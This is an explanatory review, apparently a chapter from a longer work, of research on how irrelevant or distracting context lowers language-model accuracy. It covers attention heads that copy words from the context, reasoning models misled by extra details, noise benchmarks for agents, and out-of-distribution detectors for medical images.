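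## How an unrelated sentence lowers support for the right answer

An unrelated sentence can lower a model's score for the right answer even though, unlike a misleading passage, it doesn't suggest a wrong one. For example, adding "Computers are useful." to a question about Germany's capital can lower the score for "Berlin". Researchers have traced this effect in small open models, whose internal calculations they can record and change. The added words themselves become more likely as answers, and some attention heads take less information supporting the right answer from the question.

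### Words that become likelier after one mention

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call the first effect contextual entrainment. They gave five models simple factual questions from LRE, a collection of facts grouped by relation, such as countries and their capitals. They preceded each question with a true statement of the same kind, a true statement about something else, a false statement or a single random word. They then compared the logits with and without the added text.

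Every kind of text raised the logit of the word it introduced. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random word's logit rose by 4.0 on average, and its probability rose from 0.03% to 0.35%. Part of this increase may be sensible, since a word that has occurred once in ordinary text is more likely to occur again. If so, the model is applying a pattern from its training distribution where it doesn't help.

Added text can also make a question clearer. Llama's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football" when the prompt appeared alone, and "Spanish" when a statement about another country's language was added before it.

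However, entrainment explains little of the drop in the right answer's probability. With a random word in front, that probability fell by about five percentage points on average, while the random word's rose by only 0.3 points. Most of the lost probability must have gone to words that weren't in the added text.

### Switching off the copying heads

Niu and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. They attached a switch to each of Llama's 1,024 heads and used gradient descent to find a small set whose removal most increased the right answer's lead over the word from the context. For questions about capitals, they found 36 heads.

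In one test, the added sentence was "The capital city of Germany is Moscow" and the question asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Berlin" and "Moscow" ranked second and fourth among the possible next words. With the 36 heads switched off, they ranked 53rd and 68th.

Across all the test questions about capitals, the added text normally raised the distracting capital's logit by 4.2 and the right answer's by 1.2. With the heads off, it raised them by 0.1 and 1.7. The model therefore kept the benefit of seeing an example and lost nearly all of the copying. (The right capital ranked first in every condition, so there were no mistakes to repair.)

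Niu and colleagues found different heads when they searched using other kinds of fact, and concluded that each kind has its own set of heads. But when they repeated the search using capitals five times, any two runs shared only 32% to 55% of their heads, so randomness in the search could explain much of the difference.

Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found a large set of heads in the same model that are shared across kinds of fact. They chose 80 heads using a mixture of 19 kinds of fact. Switching these off counteracted the distractor slightly better, on average, than switching off 80 heads chosen for the particular kind of fact. Of the 80 shared heads, 75 also appeared in at least one of the searches limited to a single kind of fact.

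Removing the copying restores only part of the lost accuracy. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested six models and switched off the 2% to 4% of attention heads that recurred across different kinds of fact. This nearly halved the boost a whole sentence got from appearing in the prompt. A true but irrelevant statement had cut average accuracy from 77.5% to 60.7%, and switching off the heads raised it to 64.5%. That recovers about a quarter of the loss, or nearly half if we exclude the base version of Gemma-2-9B, whose accuracy had fallen to 7.8% and barely recovered.

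### Larger models copy differently

In *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), Kukreja, Sah and colleagues repeated the entrainment experiment in Cerebras-GPT, a family of models with 111 million to 13 billion weights. Much of the same team worked on the study of Berlin and computers. The table compares the smallest model with the largest.

| Change in logit, smallest → largest model | Word from the added text | Right answer |
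|---|---|---|
| False statement | +9.69 → +2.30 | +3.20 → +1.23 |
| Related true statement | +7.06 → +3.90 | +1.35 → +3.34 |
| Unrelated true statement | +3.02 → +4.61 | +0.05 → +0.17 |
| Random word | +0.82 → +1.97 | +0.10 → −0.21 |

The largest model was much less likely than the smallest to repeat a false statement, but more likely to repeat a random word. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying from the prompt and at suppressing words that conflict with what they have learned. A random word makes no claim, so there is nothing to suppress. This explanation fits false statements better than related ones, because the related ones are true.

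The same trends appeared in the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text. A random word before a question is therefore about equally unusual for each model, yet the boost to that word grew from 1.7 in the smallest model tested to 2.8 in the largest. The word's rarity can't explain this growth, although the distribution-shift explanation could still hold if larger models depend more on the unfamiliar word.

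Adding unrelated text hardly changed the right answer's logit in Cerebras-GPT and raised it slightly in Pythia. For Pythia-6.9B, unrelated statements raised it by 0.38 on average in this experiment, while short unrelated sentences lowered it by 0.53 in *The Intrusion Pathway*. The results may differ because *The Intrusion Pathway* used different sentences and, by default, chose the most damaging one for each question.

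### Five kinds of text before one question

In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja and colleagues illustrate five kinds of context with the question about Germany.

| Text before "The capital of Germany is" | Change in the logit for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| Helpful: "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| Related: "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| Random: "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| Unrelated: "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
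| Unrelated and longer: "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| False: "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

In this example, the amount of meaningful content seems to matter more than strangeness. A stray "Calculator." lowered support for the right answer less than a fifth as much as a normal English sentence did, though it might be expected to lower it more if unfamiliarity caused the harm. The longer sentence about computers lowered support twice as much as the short one, and nearly as much as a false answer.

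Averages over many questions don't support that conclusion. In Niu and colleagues' experiments, a random word lowered support for the right answer by 1.17 in Llama-3.1-8B, about the same as the 1.23 for an unrelated sentence. In the other four models, the random word lowered it more than the sentence did. It's also debatable which text is stranger, since "Calculator." could be the heading of a web page.

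A better test adds normal sentences and varies their topic. Kukreja and colleagues compared sentences about mechanics, another country's geography, and a different fact about the same country. The fact about the same country is quite natural before a question about its capital, but it still lowered support for the right answer, so the drop doesn't require an odd change of topic.

A lower logit also doesn't necessarily mean a worse prediction. Short unrelated sentences lowered the right answer's logit in Llama-3.1-8B by 1.45 on average, but its lead over the strongest rival fell by only 0.28 because the rivals' logits also fell by most of that amount. Wikipedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens reduced the lead by 1.20, so they harmed the prediction considerably more.

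### From "Computers" to the answer position

The facts the model retrieves about Germany appear to stay intact when the sentence about computers is added. The researchers examined the MLPs, blocks of neurons in each layer that process every position separately. At the word "Germany", these blocks add information associated with the country. The researchers measured how strongly this information favoured words connected with the subject of the question over words connected with a different subject. An unrelated sentence left this measure effectively unchanged.

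The MLPs also add related information at the positions of irrelevant words, such as "Computers". Certain attention heads then copy content from the irrelevant words to the last position in the prompt, where the model forms its answer. The researchers confirmed this by replacing the content at one word's position with another word's while keeping the attention weights fixed, which shifted the heads' output towards the new word.

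Another group of heads, in the middle layers, attends strongly to text that could answer the question. These heads gave only about 1% of their attention to unrelated text, compared with 19% to 27% to the right answer in a helpful sentence, so they are unlikely to be the main reason the sentence about computers lowers support for the right answer.

To find the heads that are, Kukreja and colleagues gave every head an intrusion score,

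score = average of a × max(0, c₀ − c₁).

Here a is the share of the head's attention that goes from the last position to the added text. The head's direct contribution to the right answer's logit is c₀ without the text and c₁ with it. If a head gives 30% of its attention to the sentence about computers, and its contribution to "Berlin" falls from 0.5 to 0.2, it scores 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.09 on that question. A head whose contribution falls by the same amount but that gives the sentence no attention scores zero. The researchers call the highest-scoring heads intrusion heads.

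In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the top 20 intrusion heads is among the 36 copying heads that Niu and colleagues found for capitals. This is only weak evidence that the two groups are separate, because two random sets of these sizes would share 0.7 heads on average and none about half the time. The groups differ more clearly in position, with 17 of the 20 intrusion heads in the last third of the model's layers, compared with three of the 36 copying heads.

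### Less support from the question

The intrusion score doesn't show why a head's support for the right answer falls. The added text could oppose "Berlin" directly, or the head could be getting less from the question. A head's output is a sum over positions, so the researchers divided it into two parts,

output = P + U,

where P comes from the added text and U from everything else.

The effect is clearest in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights. When the researchers added a short unrelated sentence, direct support for the right answer fell by 2.95 across 20 intrusion heads. Of this drop, 1.41 came from words stating the relation, such as "capital", 1.08 from the subject, 0.37 from the last position and only 0.04 from the added sentence. Support for words in the added sentence rose by 7.08, of which 5.22 came from the sentence itself.

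"Computers" adds support for itself without directly opposing "Berlin", while "Germany" and "capital" contribute less than before. This can happen even though the information about Germany is still available at the position of "Germany", because the attention heads move less of it to the position where the model answers.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the pattern is similar but very small. Direct support from these heads fell by 0.06, while the right answer's logit fell by 1.45. The heads' total effect is larger because their output also affects later layers. When the researchers replaced the output of the 20 highest-scoring heads with their output from a prompt without the distracting sentence, Llama regained 24% of the lost logit and GPT-2 XL regained 93%. Doing the same with 20 random heads restored 2% in Llama and 5% in GPT-2 XL. Intrusion heads therefore contribute to the loss in both models, but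 most of Llama's loss has another source.

One control used neutral filler of the same length as the unrelated text. Compared with this filler, the unrelated text still increased support for its own words, but much of the loss of support for the right answer disappeared, so the filler must have caused a similar loss. Much of the harm may therefore come from having any text before the question, rather than from the content about computers.

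### Why masking strengthens the remaining reads

Switching off an intrusion head completely would also remove the support it still gives to the right answer. Kukreja and colleagues instead masked only the head's attention from the last position to the added text. Huynh and colleagues used the same kind of knockout in vision-language models.

If the share a of the head's attention went to the added text, the remaining weights used to sum to 1 − a, and softmax now makes them sum to one. Each grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), so the head's output changes from P + U to

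U / (1 − a).

The mask therefore removes the distracting content and also strengthens what the head gets from the question. With a quarter of the attention on the added text, the factor is 1/0.75, so the remaining contributions grow by a third. (This assumes that the head's inputs don't change, which isn't exactly true when the mask also affects earlier layers.)

In GPT-2 XL, the unrelated sentence took an average of 25% of these heads' attention. In Llama, it took 9%, nearly all of which would otherwise have gone to a marker at the start of the text. Competition for attention between the sentence and the question therefore explains the effect better in GPT-2 XL than in Llama.

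### Masking ten heads on four tasks

For a practical repair, the researchers chose about ten intrusion heads in each model, roughly 1% of the total, leaving out heads that are also important for finding answers in helpful text. They selected the heads on factual questions and reused them on four other tasks. When they recalculated the scores on each of these tasks, at least nine of the top ten heads were the same.

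GSM-IC adds one irrelevant sentence to grade-school math problems. GSM-DC adds irrelevant quantities to arithmetic problems. HotpotQA contains questions that require two Wikipedia passages to answer, and PubMedQA contains questions about medical research. In both, the researchers added irrelevant passages to the passages containing the evidence.

| Share of lost accuracy recovered | Masking about ten heads | Restoring the clean internal state |
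|---|---|---|
| GSM-DC | 57.3% | 96.7% |
| GSM-IC | 58.5% | 108.8% |
| HotpotQA | 48.5% | 85.5% |
| PubMedQA | 63.3% | 99.3% |
| Average | 56.9% | 97.6% |

Eight irrelevant passages lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on HotpotQA from 72% to 24%, and masking attention heads raised it to 58%. Masking the top 20 heads, including those that also find useful evidence, recovered only 30.5% of the lost accuracy on average across the four tasks, so the choice of heads evidently matters more than the number masked.

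The 57% average is less certain than it looks. Counting only the conditions in which the researchers tried every repair lowers the PubMedQA figure from 63% to 45% and the overall average to 52%. The samples also seem small. On HotpotQA and PubMedQA, all the accuracies without masking are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 questions. An accuracy based on 50 questions has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

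Some results are hard to explain if masking simply weakens the distractors, because the model then shouldn't do much better with more of them. On PubMedQA, masking left Mistral's accuracy at 58% with two irrelevant abstracts but raised it from 58% to 79% with four.

The same mask does almost nothing on the factual questions that the researchers used to choose the heads. In Llama, masking ten heads raised the right answer's logit by 0.009 after a short unrelated sentence, less than 1% of the average drop the sentence caused. The mask may help more on longer tasks because it acts on every word the model writes, or because several passages take more attention than one sentence. The experiments don't separate these possibilities. Many of the passages added in those tasks are also on topic, so the mask may be reducing a somewhat different kind of distraction.

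### Restoring the clean state

The second repair is much more drastic. The researchers ran each model on the prompt without distractors and saved its internal representation at the last position. They then put this clean version into the run with distractors, repeating the replacement for every word the model wrote. This recovered 97.6% of the lost accuracy on average. (The 108.8% for GSM-IC means that accuracy ended up slightly higher than it had been without distractors.)

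In Llama, the replacement came just before the last two of 32 layers. By then, the clean representation probably contains a nearly finished answer, so inserting it nearly copies the answer from the run without the unrelated sentence. High recovery therefore doesn't show that the damage begins at this point. The repair also requires the clean prompt, which could be used on its own instead.

Masking has this problem to a lesser degree, since someone must first mark the distractors, as with the knockouts in vision-language models. The researchers also tried prompts with an unrelated sentence before a helpful one. In these prompts, masking the whole context in a set of 20 intrusion heads lowered the right answer's probability in three of the five models. The mask also blocked these heads' access to the helpful sentence.

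The tests on the four tasks used base models with about seven billion weights and no chat training. In the chat version of Llama, the ten-head mask changed the right answer's logit on factual questions by +0.006 with short sentences and −0.017 with long paragraphs. Restoring the clean state worked well in that version, but for the reason above, that result is much less informative about these heads.

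Kukreja and colleagues don't explain how training produces intrusion heads, so their findings don't show whether distribution shift causes the drop in support for the right answer. The heads may attend to earlier text because it usually helps predict the next word. The harm would then come from their doing the same when the earlier text is irrelevant. Alternatively, training may never have corrected their response to unrelated sentences because such sentences rarely came before a factual question. Pythia's developers published copies of their models from many points in training, so researchers could check when the heads appear. A more direct test would be to train a copy on questions preceded by unrelated sentences. If the cause is a lack of such examples in training, the heads should stop responding to those sentences.

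## Reasoning models and agents with noisy context

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before they answer. These steps give them a chance to identify a detail as irrelevant, but also more opportunities to use it. Written reasoning removed much of the harm caused by putting meaningless words before exam questions. But with pictures, *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of models mention distractors more often than their base versions, mostly in wrong answers. Explaining such differences requires looking at the kind of detail, the model, and what determined how long the model reasoned.

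### Counting two games

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) had models count two things. One prompt begins with "You have a board game and a video game" and ends by asking how many games you have. In between are a 13% probability that the games came from abroad, a 61% probability about who gave them to you, and a friend's opinion that you probably have no more than 38 games and that the number is probably even.

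With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 4 answered 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it returned to 2 several times, but then wrote that the precise percentages "might be hinting at something more complex" and answered 26, which is 13 × 2. Like people showing the dilution effect, it treated a detail as relevant because it was stated, though no sensible reading of this prompt leads to 26.

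The researchers wrote 2,500 such questions, each with one to five distractors, and varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one test, they set a reasoning budget in the prompt and told the model to use all of it. In the other, they set no budget and ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest reasoning.

| Effect on accuracy | Prompt asks for more reasoning | Longer answers among five |
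|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 | Falls | Lower |
| OpenAI o3-mini and o3 | Almost perfect throughout | Almost perfect throughout |
| OpenAI o4-mini | Rises with several distractors | Slightly lower with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rises, then levels off | Lower |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Much lower |

Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both tests. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 got about 70% of its shortest answers right and 30% of its longest.

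Ranking answers by length gives only weak evidence that long reasoning causes mistakes, because a model that gets confused may keep writing. Suppose a model gets distracted in 30% of its attempts. Those attempts are always wrong, and they are always longer than the others, which are always right. The shortest of five answers is wrong only if the model got distracted all five times, so it is right 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵). The longest is right only if the model never got distracted, which happens 17% of the time (0.7⁵). The longest answers are far less accurate than the shortest in this example, even though length has no effect on accuracy.

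On a set of logic puzzles, asking for more reasoning generally raised accuracy in four of the nine models, but longer answers were less accurate than shorter ones in all nine.

Setting a token budget has a different weakness, because telling a model to use thousands of tokens implies that the question is hard. Gema and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which they told models that they didn't need to use the whole budget. The Claude models still did worse on the counting questions as budgets grew, so the instruction to use the full budget wasn't the only cause.

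### Detail that invites a calculation

Longer reasoning did harm only with some distractors. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or AI alignment, accuracy never fell by more than about two points. Snippets of Python code that suggested other ways of counting cut Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% at long budgets. (OpenAI's o3 did better on these the longer it reasoned, though it started lower.)

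Long reasoning may amplify the effect of irrelevant detail mainly when the detail looks usable, since a model can calculate more with a percentage or a piece of code than with a remark about the essence of an apple. Yang and colleagues report a related pattern in arithmetic, where irrelevant quantities hurt performance more on problems that needed more steps. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta got 43% of the steps right with one irrelevant statement and 19% with fifteen.

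GSM-IC, the benchmark with Maria's soap, fits this pattern less well. Its added sentences also contain numbers, but Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 did about equally well on its hardest distractors however long they reasoned. But they used fewer than 1,000 tokens on these problems, so the test may not have made them reason long enough to show an effect.

Familiar wording can also mislead a model. Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous puzzles. In one, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two of the n people in a room share a birthday, and the question is how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often tried to solve the birthday paradox instead. Adding irrelevant sentences tended to raise accuracy, especially for o3, apparently because the prompt then looked less like the familiar puzzle. But the prompt without them was already unusual, since the birthday puzzle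 normally ends with a harder question.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits, several of which had little or no correlation with grades. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to hours of study and more to sleep and stress. For a student whose grade was 7.3, it predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. Showing the model other students' habits and grades fixed most of the problem. It is reasonable to expect sleep to matter, so this looks more like a wrong guess about the data than distraction.

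### NoisyBench

Lee, Jo and colleagues tested reasoning models much more broadly in *Lost in the Noise*. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, contains 2,766 questions from 11 datasets that cover retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each question appears both alone and with random documents, unrelated chats or hard distractors added. The retrieval datasets supplied their own hard distractors. For most of the other datasets, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them, and a language model checked that they neither changed nor revealed the answer.

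The paper reports drops of up to 80%. That figure is the relative drop for a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard distractors. These are harmonic means,

11 / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/x₁₁),

which a single very low score can pull down. The small model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and this accounts for much of the 80%. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell by 45%. The table gives ordinary averages for five of the seven models.

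| Average of 11 scores | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 57.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 61.0 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.7 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40.3 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 37.2 | 26.8 |

Most of the distractors were over 12,000 tokens long, so length probably caused some of the harm. But length doesn't explain why hard distractors did the most harm, because the chats were longer than them. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain it either, because a document on the question's topic is the least surprising of the three additions.

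The same distractors affected some models much more than others. On MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, hard distractors cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.0 to 33.0, while gpt-oss-120b's score fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. Neither model's score on competition mathematics fell much. On BBQ, a test of social bias that NoisyBench counts as an alignment test, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94.0 to 60.5 with hard distractors but only to 90.0 with random documents.

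Lee and colleagues also ranked five answers per question by length. With hard distractors, longer answers were less accurate in every dataset they checked, but this ranking has the same weakness as the others.

### Agents that trust their tools

An agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search programs. Lee and colleagues turned their models into agents with retrievers and calculators. This raised scores on clean questions, but the agents did worse than the same models without tools when any of the three kinds of distractor was present. The researchers suggest that agents treat whatever a tool returns as evidence, carry early mistakes into later steps, and call more tools because of misleading text. The researchers didn't test these causes separately.

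Later benchmarks also suggest that agents rely too heavily on their tools' outputs. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) reports that performance drops sharply when researchers tamper with agents' tasks, especially with the tools' outputs. According to *AgentPerturb* (2026), agents often pass on unverified information without detecting the tampering. Corrupted results differ from irrelevant ones, however, because using a tool's output is reasonable when the task requires it. In the search tasks of *AgentGym2* (2026), noisy information lowered the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 6.4% and that of GPT-5 by 7.4%, much less than the worst drops in NoisyBench.

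### A reward for finding the useful part

Lee and colleagues tried several remedies, including training models to imitate good answers to noisy questions. This training usually made the models worse, so making noisy input familiar was not enough by itself. The researchers attribute the decline to models losing skills they already had.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, worked better. A reward for right answers raised Qwen3-4B's harmonic mean with hard distractors from 24.6 to 31.5. But this reward also strengthens lucky guesses, so the researchers added a Rationale-Aware Reward. While reasoning, the model has to write the useful information between two tags, either copied or paraphrased, and it earns the extra reward if a second model judges that this text matches a known reference.

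With both rewards, the mean rose to 33.4. The extra reward added about two points with hard distractors in each of the three models, so most of the improvement in the two smaller ones came from ordinary reinforcement learning. (The paper reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with random documents, to 55.5, but the 11 scores it lists have a harmonic mean of 44.6.)

The training prompts had at most 4,096 tokens, far fewer than most of the test prompts, so the models learned something more general than how to handle a familiar length. Scores on clean questions also rose, so part of the gain was probably a general improvement.

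### Fewer second thoughts

Irrelevant text can also make a model stop reasoning too soon. Rodionov and colleagues tested this by putting Shakespeare's plays before olympiad problems while keeping the reasoning constant. They took nearly finished reasoning by Qwen3-32B, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had the model write another 64 with and without the added text. Without it, the model finished reasoning in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, it finished in 46% and wrote "wait", a word that often introduces a second check, about half as often.

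Adding Shakespeare's plays to the start of the prompt also raised the model's confidence. With no added text, the model gave its highest confidence rating to 62% of one set of unfinished solutions. With the plays, it gave that rating to 90% of the same solutions. Because the problems and earlier steps were identical, this comparison is much better evidence of cause and effect than a ranking by length.

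To test whether more checking would help, the researchers took reasoning that models had written after the Shakespeare text and added "Wait, let's check everything again."

| Accuracy on olympiad problems | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Problem alone | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| With Shakespeare | 67.0% | 67.8% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare still in the prompt | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Extra check, Shakespeare removed | 71.8% | 69.3% |

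More reasoning helped a little, and it helped more without the plays. A prompt that demanded maximum effort raised accuracy by about three to four points in these two models but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 64.0% to 61.8%.

Shorter reasoning doesn't always lower accuracy much. After an unrelated exchange in the same chat, Gemini 3 Flash used 74% fewer reasoning tokens on graduate-level science questions, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%.

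### Earlier problems in the same context

A model's own earlier work can also become irrelevant text. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated competition problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell in all five open models, which had 7 to 120 billion weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were less affected.

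The researchers attribute the errors to competition for attention. While open models worked on the fourth problem, 10% to 16.5% of the attention in their middle and late layers went to the first three problems and their solutions. That is a small share, given that this material probably made up most of the text, and the measurement doesn't show that the attention caused the errors. The researchers also counted an answer as wrong if it reached the token limit, which is more likely after three other solutions.

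Rodionov and colleagues ran a similar test with two problems per prompt. Qwen3.5-27B solved 74.5% of problems given on their own, but only 66.8% of those placed first in a pair and 58.0% of those placed second. Earlier reasoning can't explain the loss on the first problem, because the model hadn't solved anything yet. The model may have divided its effort between the two problems, or the mere presence of another problem may have lowered its accuracy.

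Golikov and colleagues also rewrote problems in 13 unusual formats, for instance by spelling every word backwards or arranging the letters in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. The rewritten problems looked very unlike ordinary training text, but GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by only 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, a small open model, lost 53%. This suggests that unfamiliar text can harm a weak model much more than a strong one.

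### Turning reasoning on and off

Running the same model with and without reasoning avoids the problem of ranking answers. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) did this with reference texts containing stray instructions that the model was supposed to ignore. Reasoning hurt ordinary Qwen3 models with up to about 32 billion weights but helped three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The smallest of those three has 30 billion weights, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

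*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models an economics exam with an irrelevant passage added. Models that reason by default lost about as much accuracy as models that can't reason. This compares different models rather than the same model with reasoning on and off, and given the margin of error, the true difference could be several points.

Much of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in the kind of detail added and in how accurate the model already was. Invented words added to exam questions give a model nothing to reason about, so reasoning mostly gives it a chance to correct its own mistakes. The percentages in the counting questions can be used in a wrong calculation, and Opus 4 was almost always right without reasoning, so reasoning could hardly improve its score.

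Reconsidering an answer can make it worse even without distractors. In *SciΠvot* (2026), which tests judgement about scientific research, five recent models reviewed their own answers twice without feedback. The first review corrected 422 errors and introduced 302 new ones, while the second corrected 264 and introduced 305. Raising the reasoning effort from low to maximum improved four models but lowered the accuracy of the fifth, Sol, from 36.1% to 29.2%. Some of the decline on the counting questions may therefore have come from second-guessing rather than from the distractors.

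## Detecting unusual detail and training against it

Most of the experiments so far depend on a guess about how unusual an input is. Gibberish before an exam question is presumably stranger than a conversation, but few of the researchers measured how strange either was. The distribution-shift explanation has two implications that are easier to check. Inputs that reduce a model's accuracy should register as unusual, and training on similar inputs should restore the accuracy.

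### Distance from the training data

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Some detectors use the network's confidence, assuming that a network is less sure of its answer when the input is strange. Others use its features, the numbers it computes in one of its layers. A well-known detector from *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average:

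D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Here f(x) is the list of features for input x, μ_c is the average list for training examples of class c, and Σ describes how much the features vary around those averages. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance.

If the features vary independently, D is the sum of their squared deviations, each divided by that feature's variance. A feature with a standard deviation of 1 that deviates by 5 adds 25 to D. A feature with a standard deviation of 10 that deviates by 20 adds only 4. A large deviation therefore adds little to D if the feature varied a lot in training.

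### Red ink and black ink

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, tested 40 detectors on medical and industrial images. Their main test used ISIC, a public collection of skin lesion photographs. They trained networks to tell malignant lesions from benign ones on about 25,000 photographs without ink marks or colour charts. They then tested how well the detectors separated ordinary photographs from ones that contained ink or a chart.

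Red ink was easier to detect than green, purple or black ink, even though red is closer to the average reddish brown of the lesions in the training photographs. The table compares two detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random photograph with an artefact as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 50%.

| AUROC, lesion-like colours → other colours | Feature distance | Network's confidence |
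|---|---|---|
| Ink | 77.0% → 63.6% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| Colour charts | 96.7% → 95.4% | 57.5% → 55.4% |
| Digitally recoloured charts | 96.1% → 93.8% | 61.7% → 55.3% |

Averaged over the ink and the original charts, the gap was 7.1 points for the 17 feature-based detectors and 1.5 for the 13 confidence-based ones. In the last row, the researchers gave black charts to photographs that had originally contained red, orange or yellow ones, and lesion-coloured charts to the others. The gap remained, so it doesn't come from other differences between the photographs. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white often missed a person in a black gorilla suit.

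Chest X-rays provide the best evidence that the effect depends on which features the network uses. Researchers trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright, and pasted small squares onto the test images. AUROC for the feature-distance detector was 6.3% lower for the darkest squares than for the brightest. After the researchers darkened the hearts in all the X-rays and trained new networks, AUROC was 4.3% lower for the brightest squares than for the darkest.

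Anthony and colleagues suggest that the cause is the formula's division by variance. In the skin networks, the feature combinations that best separated lesion-like colours from other colours also tended to vary a lot in training (a rank correlation of 0.47), so a big difference in colour may add little to the distance. Removing the five most colour-sensitive combinations narrowed the gap for several feature-based detectors, but not all. Randomly changing the colours of training photographs worked less reliably, and strong changes lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 5.5 points.

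The size of the effect is uncertain because only 22 photographs contained red ink alone, compared with 839 for black and 1,481 for purple. Training 25 copies of each network doesn't make up for this shortage of photographs. In some layers, red ink was also no easier to detect than purple or black. A test on metal nuts adds little evidence, because it had only eight photographs for each ink colour, and the "similar" blue and the "dissimilar" black were almost equally far from the average colour of the metal.

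### What a missed detection shows

The researchers had kept ink out of the training photographs, so every photograph with ink was out of distribution, including any that a detector missed. A detector misses an unusual input when the unusual part barely changes the features, or when the detector gives that change too little weight.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that high uncertainty and a large distance between features are both different from being out of distribution. For example, a blurred photograph of a familiar animal can produce an uncertain prediction, while a kind of animal absent from the training data can produce a confident prediction and ordinary-looking features. The paper argues that larger models and more data don't remove this mismatch. Generative models, which estimate how probable an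 input is, also have limitations.

A missed input can still do harm. Accuracy on skin lesions was about 20 points lower in photographs with purple ink than in ordinary ones, and 9 points lower with black ink, although the feature-distance detector often missed these colours. A classifier may depend heavily on the same features that the detector discounts. (Some of the drop may have other causes, since the marked lesions could have been harder to classify and ink can cover part of a lesion.)

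Across the four ink colours, the drop in accuracy was only weakly related to how well the detector worked, with a correlation of 0.39. Four colours provide very little evidence for or against a relationship, so the first prediction remains largely untested. Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that unusual detail caused the mistakes, because a detector only identifies which inputs are unusual.

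### Supermarkets on a graph

The second prediction is easier to test because researchers can choose the training data. In GSM-DC, Yang and colleagues built arithmetic problems from graphs in which each node is a quantity and each arrow points from a quantity to one that depends on it. In one problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than the Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has.

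The solution follows the path 3 → 4 → 16. (The official answer is 1 because the benchmark uses arithmetic modulo 5 to keep numbers small.) The problem also gives the number of supermarkets on another campus and defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as a sum of the other quantities. Arrows can lead from the solution path to these distractor nodes but never back, so the answer doesn't depend on them. They are clearly irrelevant, whereas the relevance of the small kiwis is open to doubt.

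The researchers varied the number of distractors, m, from 1 to 15 and report that the error rate roughly follows a power law,

error ∝ m^δ,

where δ is larger for problems with more steps. For Grok-3-Beta, they give δ as 0.11 for two steps and 0.49 for five. The second figure doesn't fit the accuracies they report. On five-step problems, the error rate rose from 57% with one distractor to 81% with fifteen. An exponent of 0.49 would multiply it by 3.8 and push it above 100%. The two endpoints imply an exponent of about 0.13. Errors clearly increase with the number of distractors, but the power law is a poor guide to how fast.

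### Training with strong distractors

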